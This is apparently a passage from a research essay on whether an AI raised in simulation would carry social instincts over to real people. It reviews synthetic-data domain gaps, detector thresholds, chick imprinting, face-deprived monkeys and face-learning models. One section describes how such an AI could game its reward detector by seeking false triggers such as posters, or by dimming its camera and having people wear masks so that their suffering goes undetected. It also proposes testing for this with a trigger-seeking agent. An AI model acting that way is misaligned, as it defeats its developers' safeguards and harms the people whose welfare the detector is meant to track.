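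Moving people are also hard to study in this way. *From Frames to Sequences* (2026) notes that most large synthetic data sets of humans consist of still images, and creates moving images. Results for still images cannot show whether a gait detector would transfer from synthetic people to real ones.

### Varied rendering and adaptation

Developers have two main ways to narrow the gap without labeling real images. The first is domain randomization, which means varying the rendering so widely that the real world looks like one more variation. Suppose again that the software draws a square highlight in people's eyes and not in dolls'. If the developers instead add it at random to half of the people and half of the dolls, then

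P(highlight | person) = P(highlight | doll) = 0.5

and the highlight carries no information about which is which. Training has no reason to favor a detector that relies on it. The same applies to skin color, lighting, camera noise and background. Saleh and colleagues randomly blurred their images, changed the brightness and color, and added noise like that of a real camera.

Varied training images do not have to look realistic to be useful. *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits* (2026), a paper on detecting cowpea flowers and pods, cites work in which unrealistic but highly varied images, combined with a modest number of real ones, did better than realistic rendered images alone. That comparison is a little unfair because only the varied set included real images. Randomization also can't remove a cue that the developers never thought to vary. If every simulated person blinks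 at the same speed, blinking speed will stay a reliable sign of a person in the simulation.

The second method is adaptation to unlabeled real images. Developers collect photographs from the places where the system will work, without marking which ones contain people. They can then train a second network to repaint the rendered images in the style of the photographs, though this network may shift the edges of objects or invent details. They can also adjust the rendered images to match simple properties of the photographs, such as color and sharpness, or train the detector itself until its internal features differ little between rendered images and photographs.

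*Leveraging Synthetic Data for Enhancing Egocentric Hand-Object Interaction Detection* reports that adaptation to unlabeled images cut the gap on VISOR from 35.45 points to 12.00, and that a small number of labeled real images cut it to 1.11. The developers of a brain-like AI could use either kind of image to tune a fixed detector before the AI left its simulation, without having to show the AI any real people.

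Developers who have more labeled photographs can mix them with the synthetic images or train on the synthetic images first and the photographs second. *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) describes a version of the second approach called bridged transfer. Saleh's team used the same order for its best result on portraits.

### Speech

Most experiments with synthetic voices concern turning speech into text, which is harder than detecting a voice. A system that gets many words wrong might still detect voices well, but its errors show how much synthetic speech differs from real speech.

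In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), recognizers learned from real children's speech, from cloned voices or from both. The table gives the percentage of words they got wrong:

| Training speech | Synthetic test | Real test |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| Real only | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| Both | 1.9% | 9.2% |

Testing the first recognizer only on synthetic children's speech would have suggested an error rate about one-eighth of its rate on real children's speech. Even the recognizer trained on real children made half as many errors on synthetic speech as on real speech, so the cloned voices were probably clearer or more regular than the originals. Adding the cloned voices to the real recordings did not help.

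To find out what synthetic speech lacks, *Synthetic Twins* (2026) made synthetic copies of Turkish recordings and matched them to the originals step by step in pitch, speaker, recording channel and timing. Copying the speaker's voice partly reproduced the pattern of which sentences were difficult, while the channel and background noise changed the overall number of errors. A simulation with accurate voices but perfect microphones would therefore still lead developers to overestimate how well their system works.

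Adding a little real speech to synthetic training data can improve speech recognition a lot. *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (2026) reports a word error rate of 22.1 percent after training on 25 hours of synthetic speech. Adding one hour of real speech from the same setting reduced this to 16.8 percent, and adding five hours reduced it to 14.6 percent. But with one hour of real speech and 54 hours of synthetic speech, the error rate was 20.3 percent, apparently because the synthetic speech outweighed the real speech.

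Varying the acoustics of synthetic speech helps a speech recognizer more than adding hours of it. In *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?* (2026), a recognizer trained on real speech had an error rate of 8.68 percent. Adding an equal amount of synthetic speech left the rate almost unchanged, at 8.74 percent. When the researchers also simulated the echoes of different rooms, the rate fell to 8.01 percent.

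### Crying at home

Cry detectors show that a gap can appear even when every baby is real. According to *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025), detectors that learned from laboratory recordings had an F1 score of 65.6 percent in the laboratory and 23.6 percent on recordings from homes. A detector that learned from home recordings scored 61.3 percent. F1 combines the hit rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

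F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

The cries are much the same in both places, so most of the loss must come from the surroundings. *Infant Cry Detection Using Causal Temporal Representation* (2025) lists parents' voices, televisions and phones among the sounds that complicate home recordings. *Infant Cry Detection In Noisy Environment Using Blueprint Separable Convolutions* (2025) criticizes earlier researchers for training on clean recordings or on only a few kinds of noise. A detector trained on recordings of real cries in a simulated nursery could fail in the same way if the nursery had too little background noise.

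### Where to set the threshold

A detector usually computes a score and fires when the score passes a threshold. In an invented example, simulated people score 3 on average and other things score 0, each with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 1. If people average m and the threshold is t, then

hit rate = Φ(m − t)
false-alarm rate = Φ(−t)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The developers choose a threshold of 1.355, which catches 95 percent of simulated people. Real people turn out to average only 2, perhaps because their eyes are less sharply defined.

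| Share that sets off the detector | Threshold 1.355 | Threshold 0.355 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 95% | 99.6% |
| Real people | 74% | 95% |
| Other things | 9% | 36% |

Lowering the threshold by 1 restores the hit rate but quadruples the false alarms. The developers can choose between misses and false alarms, but no threshold gives them back the accuracy they had in the simulation. For that they would need a detector that separates real people from other things more clearly. (If they leave the threshold alone, the effect on a learned assessor depends on whether the misses are random.)

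False alarms matter more where people are rare. Suppose the AI meets 100 real people and 2,000 other things. At the higher threshold, the detector fires on 74 people and about 175 other things. At the lower one, it fires on 95 people and about 720 other things, so only about one signal in nine comes from a person. Rarity also lowers F1. At the higher threshold, F1 is 42 percent here, but it would be 81 percent if people and other things were equally common. This may explain part of the cry detectors' decline, since babies at home aren't crying most of the time.

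Adding a second detector can work better than lowering the threshold. Suppose a voice detector has the same scores as the face detector and makes its errors independently. If the conspecific flag comes on when either one fires, both can keep the threshold of 1.355 and together catch 93 percent of real people. Their combined false-alarm rate is 17 percent, less than half that of the single detector with the lower threshold. The benefit shrinks if the two detectors tend to miss the same people.

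Real systems trained on synthetic faces also look worse when false alarms have to be rare. Chettaoui and colleagues trained one version of CLIP on 500,000 synthetic faces and another on WebFace4M, a real set of about 4 million. With a threshold that lets through one false match in 1,000, the synthetic-trained version recognized 92.0 percent of true matches and the real-trained version 95.1 percent. With one false match in 100,000, they recognized 67.3 and 82.8 percent, so the gap grew from 3.1 to 15.5 points. The larger size of the real set probably explains much of the gap, because training on the synthetic faces worked better than training on CASIA-WebFace, a real set of about the same size as the synthetic one.

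One team in the *Second FRCSyn-onGoing* competition chose its threshold using pairs of synthetic faces, as developers working only in simulation would have to. Its system was 90.0 percent accurate on real faces, compared with about 93.3 percent for the version trained on real ones. The competition did not measure how much of that difference came from the threshold.

### Large detectors and well-informed developers

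These systems are far more complex than an innate detector. Saleh's largest network has about 340 million adjustable numbers, while a circuit that detects three dark blobs might have a few dozen. When Saleh's team trained networks of three sizes to judge depth from rendered people, the largest did best on real people and the smallest did worst. The blob circuit's simplicity might still help it transfer to real people. The depth result doesn't settle this, because judging depth requires a lot of detail and even the smallest network was much larger than a brainstem circuit.

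The developers also had real images, knew from years of research which kinds of variation matter in photographs, and could change their methods if a test on real images went badly. An automatic search inside a sealed simulation would have no such guidance. The benchmark scores are therefore closer to what careful developers could achieve than to what would happen by default.

### When the AI chooses what the detector sees

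These tests used fixed sets of pictures, and nobody gained anything by finding pictures that fool the detector. A brain-like AI would partly choose its own inputs, and its reward would depend on the detector, so it could come across false alarms and learn to seek them out.

This could happen quickly in the invented example. An average thing that is not a person scores 0, but the highest-scoring of 100 such things will typically score about 2.5, more than the average real person. The highest of 1,000 will score about 3.2, more than the average simulated person. If the developers raised the threshold to 3.2 to exclude it, the detector would fire on only about 12 percent of real people. An AI that adjusted a picture little by little, keeping each change that raised the score, would need far fewer attempts than one that picked things at random. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can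 fool large image classifiers.

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior came before a reward, so an AI that happened to glance at a poster and was rewarded would look at posters more often, even if it had no plan to deceive anyone. Byrnes's circuit offers some protection because the AI would also have to associate the poster with someone who seems happy, but a smiling face on the poster might be enough.

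The AI could also make its detector miss people, to avoid the penalty for their suffering. It could dim its camera, stand where faces are in shadow, or ask people to wear masks. A test with randomly chosen photographs would reveal neither problem.

Developers could require the face and voice detectors to fire together. This rule protects best against deliberate triggering, but it is also the worst for noticing people. In the invented example, it cuts the false-alarm rate from 9 percent to less than 1 percent and the hit rate on real people from 74 to 55 percent.

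Developers could also look for the triggers first. They could reward a test agent just for setting off the detector, in a simulation full of pictures, dolls, screens and other machines, and record what it finds. They could then add those things to the training set as examples of non-people and repeat the process. Each round would remove some triggers, but a more capable AI might find others that the test agent missed.

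## Animals and computer models raised on artificial companions

The machine detectors in these tests learned from sets of pictures, so they formed no attachments that could carry over to real people. Animals do form attachments, and researchers can test them by keeping a chick with a colored ball for its first days, then introducing a stuffed hen and seeing which one the chick stays with. Nobody has yet built a brain-like AI with social instincts, so these experiments come closest to showing what might happen if such an AI left its simulation.

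### Chicks raised with balls and boxes

Newly hatched chicks, ducklings and goslings learn what a conspicuous object looks like just by seeing it, and then try to stay near it. Biologists call this filial imprinting. The object is normally the mother, but chicks also imprint on plastic cylinders and computer displays. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* notes that 15 minutes of exposure can be enough. According to *Mechanisms of avian imprinting*, a chick tries to snuggle up to the object, often twittering softly, and calls shrilly when it disappears.

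In Byrnes's sketch of imprinting, a crude detector trains the gosling's assessor for about three hours, and then the assessor freezes. The assessor's output then rewards the gosling for being near the object and looking at it. Byrnes calls this plausible in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* but says he has not read the literature deeply enough to know whether it is correct.

Experiments on chicks fit the crude detector better than the permanent freeze. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes chicks that first saw a green or a blue ball and later a ball of the other color. They readily came to prefer the first ball, but long exposure to the second reversed the preference, which could not have happened with a frozen assessor.

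The first attachment did not disappear, however. In a similar experiment, researchers isolated the chicks for three days after exposing them to the second object, and the chicks went back to preferring the first. Another team got the same result with two very different objects, whichever one the chicks had met first, so a natural liking for one of them cannot explain it. *Parental behavior and newborn attachment in birds*, a 2023 review, still calls imprinting irreversible. The reversals contradict this, but the chicks' tendency to return to their first preference may explain why the idea has lasted.

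A single set of weights that had moved from one ball to the other would have no reason to move back. An assessor could behave like the chicks if its score had a part that lasts and a part that fades:

score = lasting part + fading part

In an invented example, the first ball has a lasting score of 0.6, and exposure to the second ball gives that ball a fading score of 0.9, which halves every day. After three days with neither ball, the second ball's score has fallen to 0.11 and the first ball is ahead again. If an AI's assessor worked like this, developers could retrain it on real people, test it the same day and see complete success. They would discover the problem only if they tested it again after a period without people.

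*Imprinting and Attachment* explains why imprinting can look as if it has stopped for good. Once a young bird can tell familiar things from new ones, it avoids the new ones and shows no sign of coming to prefer them. McCabe likewise concludes that the brain's ability to learn may outlast the sensitive period, the first few days when imprinting normally happens. He describes a neural network model in which connections strengthen between units that are active together, and units stay active for a while after their input ends. The model's sensitive period closes once learning has gone far enough, without a clock that turns learning off. The model also has a limited ability to switch to a second object and keeps some lasting recognition of the first.

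A further danger is that an AI attached to rendered companions might avoid real people, rather than merely fail to respond to them, and so miss the encounters that could correct it. The chicks changed their preference only because researchers kept them with the second object for a long time.

In another sketch, Byrnes suggests how avoidance could wear off. He imagines a young child whose innate detector for adults triggers fear unless a learned assessor predicts safety. If a stranger stays for a while, plays and does no harm, the assessor learns to predict safety, and the child is relaxed at the next visit. Byrnes does not feel strongly that children really work this way. The same arrangement in an AI would require a detector that fires on real people and an assessor that is still learning.

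### A built-in preference for hens

Chicks' preferences depend only partly on what they see first. Gabriel Horn's group at Cambridge found a region of the chick's forebrain that is essential for imprinting. Destroying it eliminated learned preferences for colored boxes and cylinders. But when chicks had imprinted on a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the chicken's wild ancestor, the damage only partly removed the preference, so something other than imprinting was also drawing them to the fowl.

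Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn (1992), in *Predispositions and learning*, tested chicks that had imprinted on a rotating red box. Over time, even these chicks increasingly preferred a rotating stuffed fowl to the box. A built-in preference for something more like a parent still emerged later, despite their artificial upbringing.

This is the most encouraging of the bird results for an AI that has grown up in a simulation, but the outcome depends on where the preference came from. Evolution shaped the preference among real hens, so it draws chicks toward hens. If developers tuned a detector on rendered people, it might draw an AI back toward rendered people just as persistently. The experiment is therefore a reason to base the detector on real humans, even if the AI's early companions are artificial.

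The chicks' preference is also broad. The arrangement of eyes and beak on a head seems to trigger it, and chicks will approach a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. McCabe suggests this does little harm where hens outnumber predators. The preference may also need something to activate it, such as handling or exposure to light. If an AI's detectors developed in a similar way, a test right after startup could miss them.

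Some of the original evidence about the head was indirect. *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* points out that researchers relied partly on chicks showing no preference between a whole stuffed hen and a hen's head mounted on a box. The chicks might have had a preference too small for the test to detect.

Di Giorgio, Loveland and colleagues (2017), in *Filial responses as predisposed and learned preferences*, conclude that unlearned and learned preferences depend on at least partly different parts of the chick's brain. This agrees with Byrnes's division between fixed detectors and learned assessors. The detector's location is less certain. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* links the unlearned preference for certain kinds of motion to the septum, while Byrnes puts the gosling's detector in the optic tectum, the bird's counterpart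 of the superior colliculus. The septum could be receiving signals from a detector elsewhere.

### Siblings and mothers

Young birds may attach to their companions more readily than to their parent. *Maternal and peer imprinting in mallard ducklings* reports that ducklings raised together later preferred stuffed ducklings to a stuffed hen, even if a hen had been present and calling throughout. Ducklings raised with only stuffed ducklings for company made the same choice, so the preference did not require live siblings or physical play. Ducklings each raised alone with the hen did not respond to her in the later test.

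Siblings can also affect whether a duckling bonds with its mother. In *Social interaction with siblings is necessary for visual imprinting*, Lickliter and Gottlieb (1985) let day-old ducklings follow a stuffed hen for 30 minutes and varied their company over their first three days. Only ducklings that had interacted with siblings later preferred a hen of their own species.

Similarly, an AI raised in a simulation with many other AIs and a few human-controlled characters who looked after it might become attached mainly to the other AIs. This was Byrnes's original worry in his exchange with Cannell. The ducklings' behavior suggests that including some humans in the simulation might not prevent this.

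### Chicks in virtual worlds

Justin Wood's laboratory raises chicks that have never seen a solid object. Each chick lives alone in a white plastic chamber, 66 by 42 centimeters, with screens on two opposite walls. *Computational origins of shape perception* explains that the chicks eat grain because a heap of grain doesn't keep its shape as a solid object does. In one experiment, the chick's only companion was a virtual object whose two faces differed in shape and color. The object turned once every six seconds and moved to the other screen every two hours. Ceiling cameras recorded where the chick went.

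*A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (Wood and Wood, 2015) reports that chicks learned to recognize such a companion, the first object they had ever seen, from new viewpoints after seeing only three images of it, taken 15 degrees apart. Simple models of the retina and the primary visual cortex could not account for this, so the chicks had learned more than the raw images.

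But the style of drawing matters. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* compared chicks raised with a virtual object that had surfaces and chicks raised with a line drawing of the same object. Only the chicks raised with surfaces learned to recognize their object. The result was the same whether the object turned through 60 degrees or a full circle, and with a new set of flat shapes.

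Byrnes doubted that realistic 3D graphics are worth using instead of a simple 2D world if developers plan to reuse only the AI's design. The chick results do not contradict this, since flat shapes with surfaces were enough. But they suggest that very sparse graphics could prevent a learner from forming usable concepts of its companions, which would make the test of its instincts uninformative.

All these tests used the same kind of screen the chicks were raised with. They show that a chick can generalize within a virtual world, but not that it would recognize a physical version of its companion.

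Animals can also learn an attachment to something more abstract than a particular look. McCabe describes ducklings that spent about 30 minutes following a two-part object whose parts either matched or differed in shape or color. When the ducklings then chose between new objects, those that had followed a matching pair tended to prefer another matching pair, and the others tended to prefer a mismatched one. This gives Cannell some support, because it shows that early exposure to a few examples can produce a concept that covers things that look different. However, "matching" is a much simpler concept than "a being with goals".

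Developers might be able to broaden the concept by mixing rendered and real people in quick succession. In one experiment that McCabe reviews, chicks saw two objects in turn, each for seven seconds with an eight-second gap. They later had more trouble learning to tell the objects apart than chicks that had seen each one for half an hour at a time, with the same total exposure. Rapid alternation seems to make a chick treat two things as one, which would normally help it combine different views of its mother. An AI with a similar learning rule might put a rendered person and a photographed one in the same category if it often saw one right after the other.

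### Monkeys raised without faces

Two laboratories have raised monkeys without letting them see faces, and their results conflict. Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept infant monkeys from seeing faces for 6 to 24 months and then showed them photographs. The monkeys preferred faces, both human and monkey, and could tell individual faces of either species apart. Sugita then let each monkey see only human faces or only monkey faces for a month. The monkeys soon became selective for the species they had seen and had great difficulty relearning to tell faces of the other species apart.

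If Sugita is right, these monkeys began with a broad face detector, and the first real faces they saw narrowed what they had learned. The order in which an AI met different kinds of faces after leaving the simulation would then matter. An AI that spent its first month outside among androids might become good at telling androids apart and bad at telling people apart.

In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) found no sign of such a detector. They wore welders' masks while raising three rhesus macaques by hand. The monkeys had toys, fur-covered surrogates that moved when the monkeys moved, and several play sessions a day with people. They could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain. Four control monkeys grew up in a room with other monkeys.

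Brain scans showed that by 200 days of age the control monkeys had the usual face patches, small areas of the cortex that respond more to faces than to objects. In the face-deprived monkeys these areas were weak, inconsistent or absent. But areas that respond to hands, bodies and scenes developed in the usual places, and the hand areas were larger on average than in the controls. When the monkeys looked freely at 19 pictures containing both faces and hands, all the controls looked more at the faces. All the deprived monkeys, for whom a gloved hand had been the most interesting thing to see, looked more at the hands.

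Arcaro and colleagues argue that Sugita's experiment does not really conflict with theirs. His deprived monkeys looked more at faces on average, but neither this difference nor their ability to tell faces apart was statistically significant. A nonsignificant result in a small group is weak evidence either way. *Face processing in animal models* still interprets Sugita's result as an innate response, and cites work on three-week-old rhesus monkeys, also raised without faces, that supports this interpretation. It also notes that Sugita used Japanese macaques, which may respond differently from rhesus macaques to other species' faces.

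The age at testing could explain much of the conflict with newborn research. Arcaro's team waited until the deprived monkeys were 90 days old before showing them pictures with faces, to preserve the deprivation. Human newborns tend to follow a moving drawing of a face, but this tendency fades during the second month, so a similar tendency in the monkeys might have disappeared before testing. Arcaro and colleagues reply that a preference that needs experience to survive is weak and hard to distinguish from learning. In a later letter, Livingstone, who worked on the experiment, and her coauthors accepted that regions below the cortex may drive early looking at faces, but still rejected a built-in face template.

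An early detector that fades would be a bigger problem for Byrnes's theory than a weak one that lasts. The deprived monkeys saw no faces in their first weeks, so the detector would have had nothing to fire on. By the time they did see faces, it would have faded and could not have guided their learning. An AI designer could avoid this by keeping the detector active for life.

Chicks could replace an early companion, but some of the damage to the deprived monkeys seems to be permanent. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a 2024 review from the same group, reports that the monkeys' face areas never became as strong as normal, even after later exposure to faces. It suggests either a critical period or a lasting difference in how the monkeys looked at things.

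Even so, all three joined groups of young monkeys after the experiment and got on normally, despite lacking a normal preference for faces and normal face areas. This supports Byrnes's view that other senses can make up for a missing detector. Living people had played with them every day, so the experiment shows that companions without visible faces can be enough for a monkey, but not that artificial companions would be.

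Other learners have developed responses to faces without seeing any. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports that when people blind from birth felt 3D-printed faces, the part of the brain that responds to faces in sighted people responded in them too. These people could have learned about faces by touch. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every image with a face from the training set of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The network could still categorize faces and tell them apart about as well as usual, and it developed units that respond mainly to faces, though these were less specialized.

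Experience with objects in general can therefore be enough to recognize faces. An AI raised without human faces might be able to identify people soon after leaving its simulation but still have no motive to care about them.

### Harlow's surrogate mothers

In the 1950s, the psychologist Harry Harlow separated newborn rhesus monkeys from their mothers and gave each two artificial mothers, one made of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. For half of the monkeys, only the wire figure supplied milk, but even these monkeys spent most of their time clinging to the cloth figure. Touch had a stronger effect than food, and the cloth figure did not need to look or act like a monkey.

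Harlow described a case similar to moving an AI from a simulation to the real world. A monkey was born a month early, before its cloth mother's face was ready, so the mother had a plain wooden ball for a head. After 180 days, the monkey received two new cloth mothers with painted faces. It turned both heads around to show only the blank backs, and did so again each time the experimenters turned them forward. It had accepted the new mothers' bodies but not their faces. This was a single animal, but it suggests how an AI could respond to some features of real people and avoid others that its early companions lacked.

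Attachment to a surrogate also didn't teach the monkeys much of what they needed to learn. Many monkeys raised with only surrogates behaved abnormally toward other monkeys as adults, and some of the females neglected or attacked their first infants. Similarly, if an AI sought comfort from a simulated person, developers could not conclude that it would treat others well.

Later companionship could repair some of the harm from isolation. In the early 1970s, Harlow and Stephen Suomi placed monkeys that had spent their first six months in isolation with younger monkeys, about three months old. The younger ones clung to them instead of attacking, and within about six months the isolated monkeys had recovered most normal behavior. Companions of the same age had not helped in earlier attempts. An AI might likewise need time with patient, undemanding people before it joins ordinary society.

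### Live speakers and recordings

Human babies can fail to learn from an artificial companion even when it reproduces a real person's face and voice. In Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), nine-month-old American babies spent twelve 25-minute sessions with Mandarin speakers, who read to them and played with them. Afterward they could distinguish two Mandarin speech sounds that English does not use, while babies who had similar sessions in English could not. Other babies saw and heard the same Mandarin speakers on a screen, or only heard them, and learned no more than the babies who had heard English.

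Unlike a live speaker, a recording is flat, cannot touch the baby or hand over a toy, and does not react to the baby. Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2014) found that children aged 24 to 30 months learned new verbs from a person in the room and from a person on a video call, but not from a recording of a call with another child. The video call was also flat, so the person's timely reactions probably explain why the children learned from it. However, these children were much older than Kuhl's and may have had more experience with screens.

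These results are encouraging for simulations in which human actors control the figures, because the figures would respond at the right moments. They raise a doubt about Byrnes's 2026 proposal that the AI learn partly by watching online video. But babies may learn poorly from recordings because their attention depends on social interaction, and a designer need not build that dependence into an AI. Speech recognizers, for example, learn very well from recordings. The experiments also measured the learning of sounds and words, so they do not show whether a baby could become attached to a recording.

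### A network that learned from dots

Unlike the animal experiments, one computer model moved a learner from artificial faces to real ones and measured how well its detector worked. *Learning Innate Face Preferences* (Bednar and Miikkulainen, 2003) proposes that a baby's brain trains itself on crude internal images before birth. During dream sleep, bursts of activity travel from the brainstem to the visual areas. If some of these bursts formed three spots in a triangle, ordinary learning could turn them into a preference for faces. The genome would then specify the training patterns rather than the detector itself.

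They tested the idea with a model of the visual system that had about 408,000 units. A first layer of model cortex learned to respond to edges from 10,000 patterns of random discs. A higher layer then learned from 10,000 patterns that each contained two triangles of three dark dots. Although the network had never received an image of a face, it then responded to 137 of 150 photographs of men's faces (91 percent) and to 15 of 348 presentations of natural scenes (4.3 percent).

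It responded at the center of the face in 88 percent of the photographs. It did less well when hair or glasses hid the edges of the features, or when a face looked down and light came from the front. It also responded to the faces of dogs and monkeys.

The task was harder for the network's designers than the numbers suggest. They gave the photographs two and a half times the brightness range of the drawings, so that the features would have similar contrast. With equal ranges, the network would have responded more strongly to drawn faces than to real ones. Bednar and Miikkulainen assumed that a baby's eyes adapt to the contrast around them, but the model did not simulate this, so in effect they closed part of the domain gap by hand. All the faces were also about the right size and against blank backgrounds, while the comparison images were landscapes, so the false-alarm rate is a poor guide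 to how the network would respond to dolls or posters.

In separate work they compared nine patterns, including bars, circles and top-heavy triangles. Any pattern of about the right overall size made the network respond more to faces than to other natural images, but the three dots worked best. A pattern that matched only the size of the eyes produced no preference for faces. An AI's designers could run the same comparison if they had photographs of real people.

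After this artificial preparation, the network learned from real faces in front of natural backgrounds. According to preliminary results, it learned them faster and more reliably than a network without the preparation. Real faces then gradually replaced the initial pattern, and the network's response to simple drawings declined, much as babies' preference for them does. The network could change because it kept learning and because the dots had already made it respond to most real faces.

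The model also suggests how to reconcile Byrnes's proposal with the finding that a monkey's superior colliculus gets its visual signals through the cortex. If internal patterns trained a particular area of the cortex to respond to faces before birth, the genome could connect that whole area to a fixed circuit, and Byrnes would no longer need a completely separate visual processor. This is still a hypothesis, because when Bednar and Miikkulainen wrote, researchers could measure the timing of the bursts but not their shape.

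### A crude signal for hands

The model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman shows that an inaccurate built-in rule can still train a good detector. Its only built-in rule for finding hands is to detect a "mover", something that enters a small, still patch of the image, leaves within a second, and changes how the patch looks. A hand picking up a cup fits this description, but so does a rolling ball that knocks something aside.

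Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, compared this rule with more general ways of finding something worth learning about. Each method picked 2,500 regions from videos of people:

| Method | Regions that contained a hand |
|---|---|
| Movers | 64.7% |
| Any motion | 16.8% |
| Features typical of people | 1.8% |
| Visually striking regions | 0.5% |
| Regions likely to contain an object | 0.2% |

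About a third of the mover regions were mistakes, but when a classifier trained on them reported a hand, it was right 97 percent of the time. At first it found only 2 percent of all hands, mostly ones that were grasping something. The model then followed each hand for up to two seconds to collect new poses, and used the position of the face and arms to find hands that looked unfamiliar. After three rounds, it did nearly as well as a system trained on hands that people had labeled. The learned concept was now much broader than the signal that started it, as Cannell's proxy matching requires.

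Each mover event also paired an image of a face with a direction, and the model learned from these pairs to tell where people look. Its estimates of gaze direction for people it had never seen were about as accurate as those of two human observers.

Ullman and colleagues trained a classifier on videos of hands seen from their owner's viewpoint. When tested on other people's hands handling objects, it was right less than 5 percent of the time. An AI that knew its own simulated body well might therefore still fail to recognize the same parts in others. This weakens the hope that an AI will automatically connect itself with others because they are similar.

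The model learned from real videos and was then tested on real videos, so it never had to transfer from artificial examples to real ones. Ullman and colleagues predicted that if young monkeys often saw a mechanical device moving objects, the brain areas that respond to hands might come to respond to the device as well. Babies might similarly begin to expect hand-like behavior from it. In a simulation where robot arms or invisible forces moved most objects, an AI with a mover rule could learn that hands look like robot arms or that they are invisible.

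### A possible experiment with artificial chicks

*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024) compares chicks from controlled chambers with artificial networks, and argues that chicks suit this work because an experimenter can control everything they see. Researchers could combine these methods by putting a simulated agent in a virtual copy of such a chamber. They would give it a fixed three-blob detector, a learned assessor, and a reward for staying near whatever the assessor scores highly. After the agent had grown attached to a rendered companion, they would replace the companion with video of a real animal or person.

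Some agents would have an assessor that stopped learning after the first days, and others would have one that kept learning. The team could switch the detector off in half of each group to see how much it contributed. A second test after several days alone would show whether the first attachment returned, as it did in chicks. Such an agent would be far simpler than a brain-like AGI, but it would go from rendered companions to real ones, which is the change that matters here.
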